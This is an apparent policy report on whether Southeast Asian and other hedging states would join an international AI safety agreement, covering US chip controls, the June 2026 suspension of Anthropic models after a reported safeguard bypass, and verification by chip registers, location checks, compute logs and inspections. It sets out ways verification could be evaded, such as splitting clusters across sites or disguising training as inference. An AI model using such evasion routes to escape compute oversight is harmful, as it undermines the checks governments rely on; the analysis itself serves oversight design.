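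Brazil, India and Indonesia agree on where AI rules should be negotiated. All three belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies whose leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with respect for national laws and help for developing countries. An agreement negotiated by a small group of rich states, as in Paris, would be harder for all three governments to accept.

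Governments' priorities also differ from those of most people campaigning for AI safety. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to build skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups put safety first, as Tanner and colleagues point out. The ranking covers governments in general, so it doesn't show what Vietnam or Indonesia wants, but it matches the reasons Indonesia gave for joining WAICO.

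### Rules in Southeast Asia

ASEAN's main text on AI is the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which its digital ministers adopted in February 2024 and later extended to generative AI. The guide is voluntary and offers companies that design or use AI principles such as transparency, fairness, security and accountability, with advice on applying them. It excludes military uses and does not require governments to report anything to their neighbours.

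DEFA is different because it is legally binding. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). Its AI provisions are probably among the less demanding. In 2023, ASEAN adopted a framework for the talks that placed AI under "emerging topics", on which members planned to cooperate rather than harmonise their laws. After the signing, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, listed payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as the priority projects.

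Accounts differ on when DEFA takes effect. Gan hoped to have the first projects ready in early 2027, and some headlines gave that as the date for the agreement itself. Singapore's trade ministry said it would enter into force 180 days after signature, which would be 13 May 2027, and Ranosa-Joshi (2026) gives the same interval in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push*. In July, however, Simanjuntak had warned that signature is not ratification and expected members to ratify at different speeds, partly because of disagreements over storing data domestically. The e-commerce agreement that DEFA replaces was signed in January 2019 but took effect only in December 2021.

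DEFA also lets members that are ready start a project while others join later. Gan presented this as a way to avoid moving at the pace of the slowest member. The same flexibility would be risky for AI safety. If Singapore reported large training runs and a neighbour did not, developers would have an obvious reason to move to the neighbour. ASEAN could still use DEFA's committees and common definitions if it ever negotiated AI duties, and that may be DEFA's main value for safety.

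Vietnam has the region's first AI law. The National Assembly passed it in December 2025, and it had taken effect by early March 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on the riskiest. This gives the government some powers over private companies, but the law mainly concerns harm that AI products could do to their users or the public. To carry out an agreement on frontier models, the government would need the power to make data centre operators report what foreign customers are training, and Vietnam would probably have to pass another law to get it.

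### Reading the overlaps

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the end of June, signed the agreement on the Chinese-sponsored WAICO three weeks later and backed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. South Africa is in WAICO and signed the call, while Indonesia has a binding trade agreement with the United States and is a founding member of WAICO. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have made states choose between them. A safety agreement could therefore recruit states from both groups, and Britain's planned Manchester Compact will presumably try to.

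States can easily belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO only because the duties are so light. If Pax Silica required its members to withhold chips from countries that had failed an American test, and WAICO required its members to share technology freely, Kazakhstan could not meet both obligations. An AI treaty with a trade condition could create the same conflict, so membership of both groups today is weak evidence that a state would stay in both once doing so required sacrifices.

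The number of texts a state has signed is a poor measure of its commitment for a similar reason. Kaplow argued that a state's record across agreements with different burdens reveals its preferences. Most of these AI texts impose almost no burden, so other governments learn little more from four signatures than from one. Vietnam has an AI law in force and one confirmed entry in the table, while several governments with more entries have no such law.

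Alliances explain little about which states have signed, as with the nuclear and chemical treaties. Türkiye, a NATO member, signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, but the Philippines, also a US treaty ally, did not. Hosting large data centres explains little either. Singapore and the UAE signed, while Malaysia and Indonesia did not, though all four have attracted heavy investment in AI computing.

All five hedging states that signed the call also have an Additional Protocol in force, so they already accept the IAEA's wider access. Of the ten states in the table that did not sign, four have a full Protocol in force, India has one limited to its civilian programme, and Malaysia, Laos, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have none in force. Fifteen states are too few to rule out chance, and a government can endorse "exploring" verification without intending to host it. But those five would be a good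 first group for a sponsor seeking hedging states willing to discuss inspection.

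## What terms could an AI agreement offer them?

Hedging states signed most of their AI texts quickly because the texts required little of them. They would want something in return for accepting duties that affect their data centres, most obviously a dependable supply of the chips and models those centres need. The United States interrupted that supply twice in 2026.

### What they have at stake

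In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35.2% of all approved investment (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each.

Malaysia has also committed much of its power supply. Its 117 approved data centres could draw up to 23,500 megawatts at once, more than the 22,500 that the energy ministry expects the whole country to need in 2027. Many will never draw their maximum. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may lock in a price by reserving electricity long before they have customers, and may earmark half of it for Chinese clients.

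Official forecasts of data centres' actual electricity use vary widely. The ministry expects them to take 11% of Malaysia's power demand in 2027 and 21% in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). An earlier government projection was 31% of electricity use in Peninsular Malaysia alone by 2035, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center growth to drive power investment, says Moody's* (2026). Whichever forecast is closer, utilities have to build power stations before the demand arrives. The rating agency Moody's estimates that new power stations will cost RM80–95 billion over the next decade, so a halt in chip supplies could leave Malaysia paying for plants with too few customers.

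Its neighbours have different stakes. Indonesia's Batam campus will use 360 megawatts, in a country that had blackouts in mid-2026, as Wong and colleagues note. Singapore, short of land and power, stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 and now gains influence by setting standards for them. Thailand has welcomed both American and Chinese investment. Amazon plans to invest more than $5 billion there, and in January 2025 the government approved a $3.8 billion project by TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese.

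None of the four makes advanced AI chips or trains frontier models. Malaysia's former trade minister said that neutrality included buying chips from both Nvidia and China's Huawei, and Chinese models are much cheaper than American ones. But the best chips and models are American, so a country that switched to Chinese suppliers would get worse technology.

### The June 2026 cut-off

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, as Brookings explains,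 so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor software flaws, and said other public models could find the same ones. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department could reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

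The episode is awkward for anyone designing an AI safety agreement, because officials justified the order as a safety measure. A serious regime would sometimes have to withdraw a dangerous model at short notice, and its sponsors could not honestly promise otherwise. Hedging governments can more reasonably object that the order singled out foreigners and came without stated reasons or any appeal. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

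### Chip controls and diversion

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, including those from Taiwan. Some Chinese companies allegedly got around the controls by obtaining chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, who shipped them on to China. Others rented computing power over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, a practice the industry generally regarded as legal.

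A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets both. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that sells large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

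The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company is American. Google can therefore expand in Malaysia as long as the exporter files reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. BIS threatened import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had eased the policy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. A Southeast Asian government could fairly ask why it now faced new restrictions when Washington had just relaxed some of China's.

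On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they were diverting chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that one of these entities, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating Megaspeed.

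By 13 November, before the American rule was out, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped, according to banking executives cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Malaysia then told data centre operators to comply with the rule and not to host or serve the blacklisted firms.

### What Malaysia and Indonesia have already promised

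Malaysia and Indonesia both signed trade agreements with the United States that cover export controls. The terms below come from the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and the *Indonesia – United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

| Term | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Align with all unilateral US controls in force | Align with US controls |
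| Firms on US blacklists | Cooperate with a view to restricting dealings | The same |
| What the US offers for this | It "may" take the cooperation into account when applying its own controls | The same |
| Entry into force | 60 days after both sides confirm that they have completed their legal steps | 90 days after |
| Notice needed to leave | 180 days | 30 days |

The exchange is lopsided because each government promises to follow rules that Washington can change alone, and receives no promise of chips. According to *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, from Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, Indonesian officials presented their agreement as purely about trade because the United States had dropped articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea and border security. The agreement still included the clause on export controls.

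Malaysia has signed but not ratified its trade agreement with the United States. In July 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would consult members of parliament before the government decided, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In late November he was still negotiating over tariffs and expected the talks to run into early 2027, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). Malaysia is already doing some of what the export-control clause requires without being legally bound. The government seems to have responded faster to the immediate threat to its chip supply than to the agreement.

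### Assured access to models and chips

No document on AI that these states have signed guarantees them access to frontier models. The closest proposal is Simanjuntak's, that ASEAN members bargain together for advance notice before Washington restricts their use of the models. Notice would have made the June cut-off less disruptive but would not have prevented it.

A stronger guarantee could treat models and chips differently. A government that withdrew a model on safety grounds would also have to withdraw it from its own citizens and explain its reasons to the other parties. For chips, any data centre that met the agreement's reporting rules could receive the exemption that BIS now gives to American-owned buyers.

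This would cost little money, since companies want to sell these products. The United States would lose some discretion, above all over Chinese customers. It could also break the promise most easily, as a single letter was enough in June. Even then, chips already installed would keep working, and nobody could recall a downloaded model. A cautious government would therefore value hardware on its own soil and downloadable models above any guarantee of an online service.

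Access to scarce supplies has been the most effective inducement for getting states to accept nuclear limits, and it worked better in a specific deal, like the one with the United Arab Emirates, than as the NPT's general promise to share nuclear technology.

Another nuclear precedent is the IAEA's reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. Members that meet their safeguards duties can buy from it if their normal supply fails. Donors gave $150 million to set it up. An AI equivalent could be a stock of computing capacity spread over several member states, which any party could use during a cut-off. But uranium keeps for decades, while AI chips become outdated within a few years, so donors would have to keep paying to replace them.

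### Shared computing and testing centres

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers pool some large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing. It estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. The European Union has struggled to fund even a smaller plan. In 2025 it announced a €20 billion goal for AI "gigafactories", but the tender it opened in July 2026 offers at most €10 billion of public money, and member states still compete over where to put the computers. ASEAN has much less money, and its members would probably compete over location too.

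Shared ownership would not protect a centre from its suppliers either. Japan's national AI project will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it remains exposed to American export controls. Washington might also see a pooled project as a rival and attach conditions to its chip licences.

A testing centre is much more realistic, because it needs only skilled staff and moderate computing power, and Singapore already has an AI safety institute that could host one. Richer members would have to pay for it. Developers could undermine it by withholding their models, so the agreement would have to require access. The IAEA's technical aid is popular but has no clear record of bringing states into the NPT, and a testing centre might do no better at attracting members. However, five hedging states signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, which asks for trusted evaluation in every region, so a centre might appeal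 to them.

### Funds and staff for regulators

Malaysia has been fairly specific about the help it needs. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (1 December 2026) reported that Johari had asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. His officials lacked proper records and were struggling to enforce the American rules. Some of this information must already exist, because exporters have to report shipments that use the exemption for American-owned buyers, and sharing it would cost almost nothing.

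Staff are harder to find. Wong and colleagues report that Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year, so a regulator would compete with the data centres for the same people. Donors could pay the salaries but might lose interest after a few years. A levy would be a steadier source of money. At 0.1% of the data-centre and cloud investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, it would have raised about RM124 million.

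Malaysia did not ratify its Additional Protocol despite years of nuclear training. The prospects look better for an AI agreement, because ministers are asking for the help themselves and waiting for it hurts an important industry.

### Seats in governance

The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 seats divided by region, and four of Asia's nine normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. An AI agreement could similarly reserve some regional seats for the states that host the most computing capacity. Malaysia or Indonesia could then sit on its council as a host state, although neither has a frontier developer.

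Council seats would cost no money, but the great powers would have to share control. Once the treaty granted a seat, they would find it hard to take back. They could still make it worthless by deciding everything important elsewhere, as the United States does when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes chip rules. The council would therefore need real powers, such as reviewing cut-offs or setting the thresholds at which duties begin.

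The chance to take part from the start could attract hedging middle powers to an AI agreement. States hurried to join the Chemical Weapons Convention before it took effect, while they still had that chance, and Indonesia wanted a similar role in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

### A trade condition

A trade condition would stop members from supplying advanced chips, and perhaps cloud computing, to states outside the agreement. The chemical weapons ban had a similar rule, but its deadline seems to have had a small effect because the rule covered few goods. Advanced chips are a better target because they come from few suppliers and an AI industry needs them. Cloud computing is harder to restrict because a customer abroad can rent it through a local subsidiary. Operators would have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, as the American rule now requires.

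Host states would bear much of the cost. The former project manager whom Mustaffa interviewed thought up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the American rule. If China stayed outside an agreement, the agreement's trade condition would drive away the same customers. Chinese chipmakers could also undercut the condition by selling to other countries outside the agreement. Members could weaken it by making an exception for a favoured partner, as nuclear suppliers did for India.

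The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is probably the best precedent for combining trade restrictions on non-members with benefits for members. It barred members from importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members. This made staying out unattractive, but China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for poorer countries' compliance costs. Both had joined by 1992, and the fund seems to have persuaded them.

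Southeast Asian governments already face a trade condition that the United States wrote and can change overnight. A treaty rule with published criteria could be an improvement, but only if members no longer needed American licences, since otherwise they would have to satisfy two sets of rules. Malaysia might find the two incompatible. Once it ratified its trade agreement with the United States, it would have to align with every unilateral American control in force, including controls on other members of the AI treaty.

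Washington may also object to overlapping memberships. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would tell partners they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Since the draft does not name China, its wording could cover an independent AI safety body as well as WAICO.

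### A framework convention with later protocols

Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention, which would be the easiest form for a hedging government to accept because the first step commits it to so little. But any party could stop there, breaking the implied promise to go further, and delay would harm the people who need quick protection from AI risks. Ozone negotiators needed only two years to get from a convention to a protocol, but the 1992 climate convention did not have a protocol in force until 2005.

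A framework agreement with lenient initial terms may not reassure a government that expects later protocols to hurt a major industry. Indonesia, which has a large tobacco industry, had still not joined the World Health Organization's framework convention on tobacco in 2025, more than twenty years after the convention was adopted.

Sponsors could shorten the delay by opening a protocol with light obligations at the same time as the convention. Incident reporting is the natural subject for it. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, and it entered into force a month later.

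### Duties scaled to computing capacity

An agreement could apply the same rule to every party, with duties that increase with the computing capacity on a party's territory. Laos would have almost no duties, Malaysia would have more, and the United States would have the most. India might find this easier to accept than a treaty that gives special rights to listed states, since it joined the chemical weapons ban partly because the rules were the same for every party.

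Host governments and data centre operators would pay, so both would have a reason to stay just below each threshold. The American rule on linked data centres is one way to deal with operators who split their sites to do this. Even the smallest AI host should make a short yearly declaration, to avoid the gap that the IAEA's original small quantities protocol left.

Choosing the threshold would be contentious. At an H100's rough training speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the 760 chips allowed by the American limit could reach the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about fifteen days. Any fixed threshold would also allow more capable models as training methods improved. The Montreal Protocol handles a similar problem by letting its members tighten the schedules for chemicals it already controls without a new round of ratifications. If they can't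 reach consensus, a large majority can approve the change. A hedging state would probably accept such a rule only if host states had enough votes to block a change.

### Longer transition periods

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. Ten years would make little sense for AI, but passing a new law and setting up a working regulator can easily take three or four years. The American rule gives affected data centres 90 days.

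A long transition shifts the risk to everyone else, because developers could move their work to countries where the duties had not yet begun. A government given extra time can also break the bargain by asking for more. Even the United States and Russia missed their deadlines for destroying chemical weapons. Setting a separate date for each task would be safer. For example, a government could register its large data centres within a year and require them to report training runs once it had passed a law. The agreement could also withhold part of the assured access until each task was complete.

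### Regional implementation through ASEAN

The Megaspeed case spans three ASEAN members, so no single national regulator could have seen the whole chain. A shared register of chip importers and large data centres would address that gap at little cost. Malaysia says it is already working with Singapore on smuggling. Singapore will also chair ASEAN in DEFA's first year in force, when members will be setting up committees that could take on the work.

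ASEAN is the weak point because it works by consensus and has never used the fact-finding procedure in its nuclear-weapon-free zone. Simanjuntak also doubts that its members would bargain as a bloc, since those with the most to offer, such as the minerals producers Indonesia and the Philippines, gain by making their own deals. ASEAN could keep the records and train the staff, but a global body would have to set the duties, or one reluctant member could weaken them for everyone.

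### Coercion and the spread of risk

Many governments would see it as coercion if trade depended on joining. An AI agreement could look as unequal to them as the NPT if American companies kept training larger models while other countries lost access to chips for refusing to sign. Supporters can reply that chips already come with conditions and that a treaty would at least give the affected countries a vote on them. But those countries would have no real vote if a few governments wrote the text and invited the others to sign it.

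An offer of chip supplies in return for accepting limits is stronger if the limits also bind the chip exporters, and if outsiders can keep their supplies by meeting the same standards. The Montreal Protocol has a similar clause that allows trade with a non-member once the parties decide that it fully complies. Such a clause might suit a hedging government that accepted the substance of an agreement but did not want to be seen joining it.

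Generous access raises the opposite worry, that each new data centre is another place where someone could train or steal a dangerous model, and that each new user might misuse the models. Anthropic admitted in June that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible for any provider. Nuclear history gives the worry some support, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

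Defenders of access answer that refusing it achieves less than it seems to, because Chinese models close to the frontier can be downloaded at very little cost. Developers can monitor how customers use a hosted model and cut off those who abuse it, but they can't do this once people run a model on their own machines. This is a good argument for guaranteeing access to hosted models, but not for shipping chips without conditions. Sponsors could sensibly limit the chip guarantee to data centres that disclose their customers. Malaysia's trade ministry is already trying to obtain similar records.

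## What inspection would an AI agreement need on their territory, and would they accept it?

Verification of an AI agreement has to find large undeclared clusters of linked chips and check what the declared clusters are doing. About the mildest measure an agreement could require is a list of companies that import AI chips, which Malaysia already wants for its own purposes. The strictest would have foreign inspectors working inside data centres around the clock.

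### Registers of chips and data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the simplest scheme, in which owners tell a central regulator which AI chips they have and where, and update the entry when they sell one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. Each government would have 120 days to list every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available. Governments would then update their lists at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice of any transfer. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction.

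A register shows only the capacity that owners declare, so it misses smuggled chips unless the regulator has a second source to compare it with. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests using reports from chip makers and sellers, and notes that such methods depend on companies cooperating with the authorities. Registers need no new technology, but cloud companies would have to disclose their capacity in each country, which would be useful to their competitors. The host government would also have to list its own machines, and a defence ministry can easily own more than 16 AI chips.

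### Power and satellite monitoring

A hundred thousand H100s need about 130 megawatts, including cooling, so a site of that size is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, shows why small data centres are a problem. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A small data centre's steady power demand looks much like that of a hospital, hotel or cold store, and its owner can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site.

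Satellites can observe sites without the host's permission, and the draft treaty would forbid governments to hide sites from them. Monitoring electricity use would require the utility to hand over metered consumption, since the capacity an operator has reserved is a poor guide to what it uses. Neither satellite images nor electricity data show what the chips are doing.

### Chip location checks

A location check tests whether a chip is still where its owner registered it. A trusted server sends a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. This would expose a chip that someone had moved from Johor to Shenzhen. It would have difficulty distinguishing Johor from Singapore or Batam, which are in three different countries but within about 100 kilometres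 of one another.

The check also misses a chip that stays in Johor but is used by a customer in China, the practice that the American rule of November 2026 targets. If an owner unplugs a chip, it stops responding, and an inspector then has to find out why.

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study of controls built into chips, which estimated that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure ones might be ready in months. A location check alone discloses little. But the draft treaty would also permit controls that let its governing council switch chips off remotely, and a government that remembers the June cut-off of Anthropic's models is unlikely to welcome that.

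### Records of computing use

Data centres both train models and run finished ones for customers, which is called inference. Inspectors need records of the computing work to tell the two apart.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log the type of work, user and model for all its chip-hours. An auditor would then check how many of those hours went to making models more capable. They admit that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat.

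Cloud firms will worry that such records expose their customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to address this. The operator keeps the data, and the device gives inspectors only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data that do not reveal it. Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and have a secure computer check the data behind them without showing it to anyone. Both sides must trust the device, and the checks could slow down the service. Monitoring traffic between chips inside the building would require additional devices.

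*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes another approach, which checks declared work against the electric current that the chips draw. Its sources include recordings of H200 chips that were training models while declared to be serving customers, probably the form of cheating that inspectors would fear most.

These methods are still at the research stage. A host government would have to reveal little itself, but it would need the legal power to make foreign cloud firms keep the records.

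### Inspectors on site

The draft treaty would subject every declared cluster to continuous checks, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The treaty's technical staff could also limit the speed of the links between chips, because training needs much faster links than inference. If the staff still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

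To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to submit all its code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present, would then have to agree in writing. They could not take any data away.

These checks would detect large training runs at a known site more reliably than remote methods would. They would be much worse at detecting dangerous uses of an existing model, as Scher and colleagues concede. The cameras and seals are mature technology that the IAEA has used for decades, but the methods for interpreting a cluster's activity are still immature.

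For undeclared sites, the draft treaty provides for challenge inspections, which would require a government to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also includes whistleblower programmes, because people may report what instruments miss. The draft treaty would require members to offer whistleblowers asylum, which could be its most awkward clause for a hedging state. Malaysia, for example, would have to offer asylum to a Chinese engineer who had informed on a Chinese company.

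### Access to test models

Evaluators can also test the model itself, wherever the developer trained it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Testing can reveal dangerous abilities, but only in models that evaluators know about. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Testing is the most intrusive method for American and Chinese developers, but it would require almost nothing of most hedging states, which have no frontier models to hand over.

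### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The size of the sites that inspectors must visit follows from a simple formula. Training time is

T = C / (N × f × u),

where C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, f is the speed of each chip in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed the training run actually uses.

An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the low numerical precision that some developers use for training. With u = 0.4, a cluster of 50,000 such chips performs 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations a second, so it would finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 5,000 would take about 290 days. The power figures below assume 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

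| Cluster | Power | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | 65 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 5,000 chips | 6.5 MW | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 500 chips | 0.65 MW | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

Suppose an agreement required inspections at any site that could finish a forbidden run within 90 days. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, this would cover sites with about 16,000 chips or more, drawing 21 megawatts. A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would lower the threshold to 1,600 chips and about 2 megawatts. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> would lower it to 160 chips and about 0.2 megawatts, which a large supermarket might use.

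### Which sites in the region would need inspectors

At a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, the Batam campus would qualify, because its 170,000 accelerators could complete a run of that size in under nine days even if they were no faster than the chips in the example. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres average about 200 megawatts of maximum demand, so almost any of them could qualify if its owner filled it with AI chips. Many will hold ordinary servers, so a register would narrow the list.

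A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would add many more sites, including university and company clusters. Hosts already have some practice with clusters that small, because American licensing starts at around 760 H100s, about half the size of the smallest cluster the limit would cover.

Scher and colleagues want to track AI chips through manufacturing, testing, packaging and assembly, so inspectors would need access to any Malaysian packaging plant that handles them, as well as to data centres.

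Counting chips site by site would also miss clusters split between sites. A customer could rent 800 chips in Johor and 800 in Batam and link them, and neither site would reach the 1,600-chip threshold. Links between distant sites would slow training, but the draft treaty still counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together. To enforce that, Malaysia and Indonesia would have to compare their customer records.

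### What Anthropic's figures do to the threshold

The first laws on frontier AI also relied on training compute. California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). An agreement with a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would have missed them.

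Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs since June. McCandlish said this threshold might cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient.

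David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs would burden smaller developers and favour richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times higher. Both figures could be right if the largest models use far more computation than the rest.

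backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more, and that the question is how much compute dangerous abilities need. That is the right question, but the answer keeps moving. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to drop to 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years to catch the same models.

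Lower limits also require more accurate records. A 6% error in the logs of a 50,000-chip cluster could hide the work of 3,000 chips. Those chips would need well over a year to reach 10<sup>26</sup> but only about seven weeks to reach 10<sup>25</sup>.

Most of these models would still have exceeded the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>. The disclosure makes that ceiling look less extreme, but it also shows how many small sites a strict agreement would have to monitor. In an emergency, the head of the draft's technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the council would have to approve any change lasting more than 30 days. A host state could therefore have dozens more of its sites opened to inspection by a decision it had no vote on.

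An agreement could rely less on compute. Kaplan's article considers limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using it to pace development. Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as coding. Inspectors would check such limits mainly at the developer's offices, so host states would have less to do. Those states would still need registers and inspections to make sure no developer was secretly training a model on their territory.

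### Equal duties

The draft treaty's limits are more equal than the NPT's, because its ban on large training runs applies to the United States and China as well as everyone else. Control would be less equal than under the NPT. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council, and either could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory, a power Malaysia would not have. The technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, and no other member would have the same right to that information.

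Sixteen H100s can reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week. Under the rules on medium-sized runs, an Indonesian university that wanted to run them for two weeks would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector on its campus. India, which rejected the NPT over unequal status, would almost certainly refuse such a rule, and Indonesia would have good reason to refuse it too.

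Scher and colleagues can reply that nothing works without the two leading AI powers and that the council could admit others. The two would also pay the regular budget. These are fair reasons to give them seats, but they don't explain why only their inspectors should approve a run in Indonesia. International staff could approve it instead. Stopping a challenge inspection could also require a large majority of a wider council, as under the chemical weapons ban, so that no government could block an inspection on its own.

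The draft also allows lighter checks at facilities that matter for national security. Military data centres in any country would qualify, but most are in the great powers, and Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement could suffer if members thought this unfair.

### Whose secrets

Brazil covered its centrifuges to protect its own design from inspectors. In Johor's data centres, most of the valuable secrets belong to foreign tenants, so the host government has less to lose from an inspection than the American or Chinese company renting the building. Resistance would probably come from that company and its government, while the host would worry about losing the tenant.

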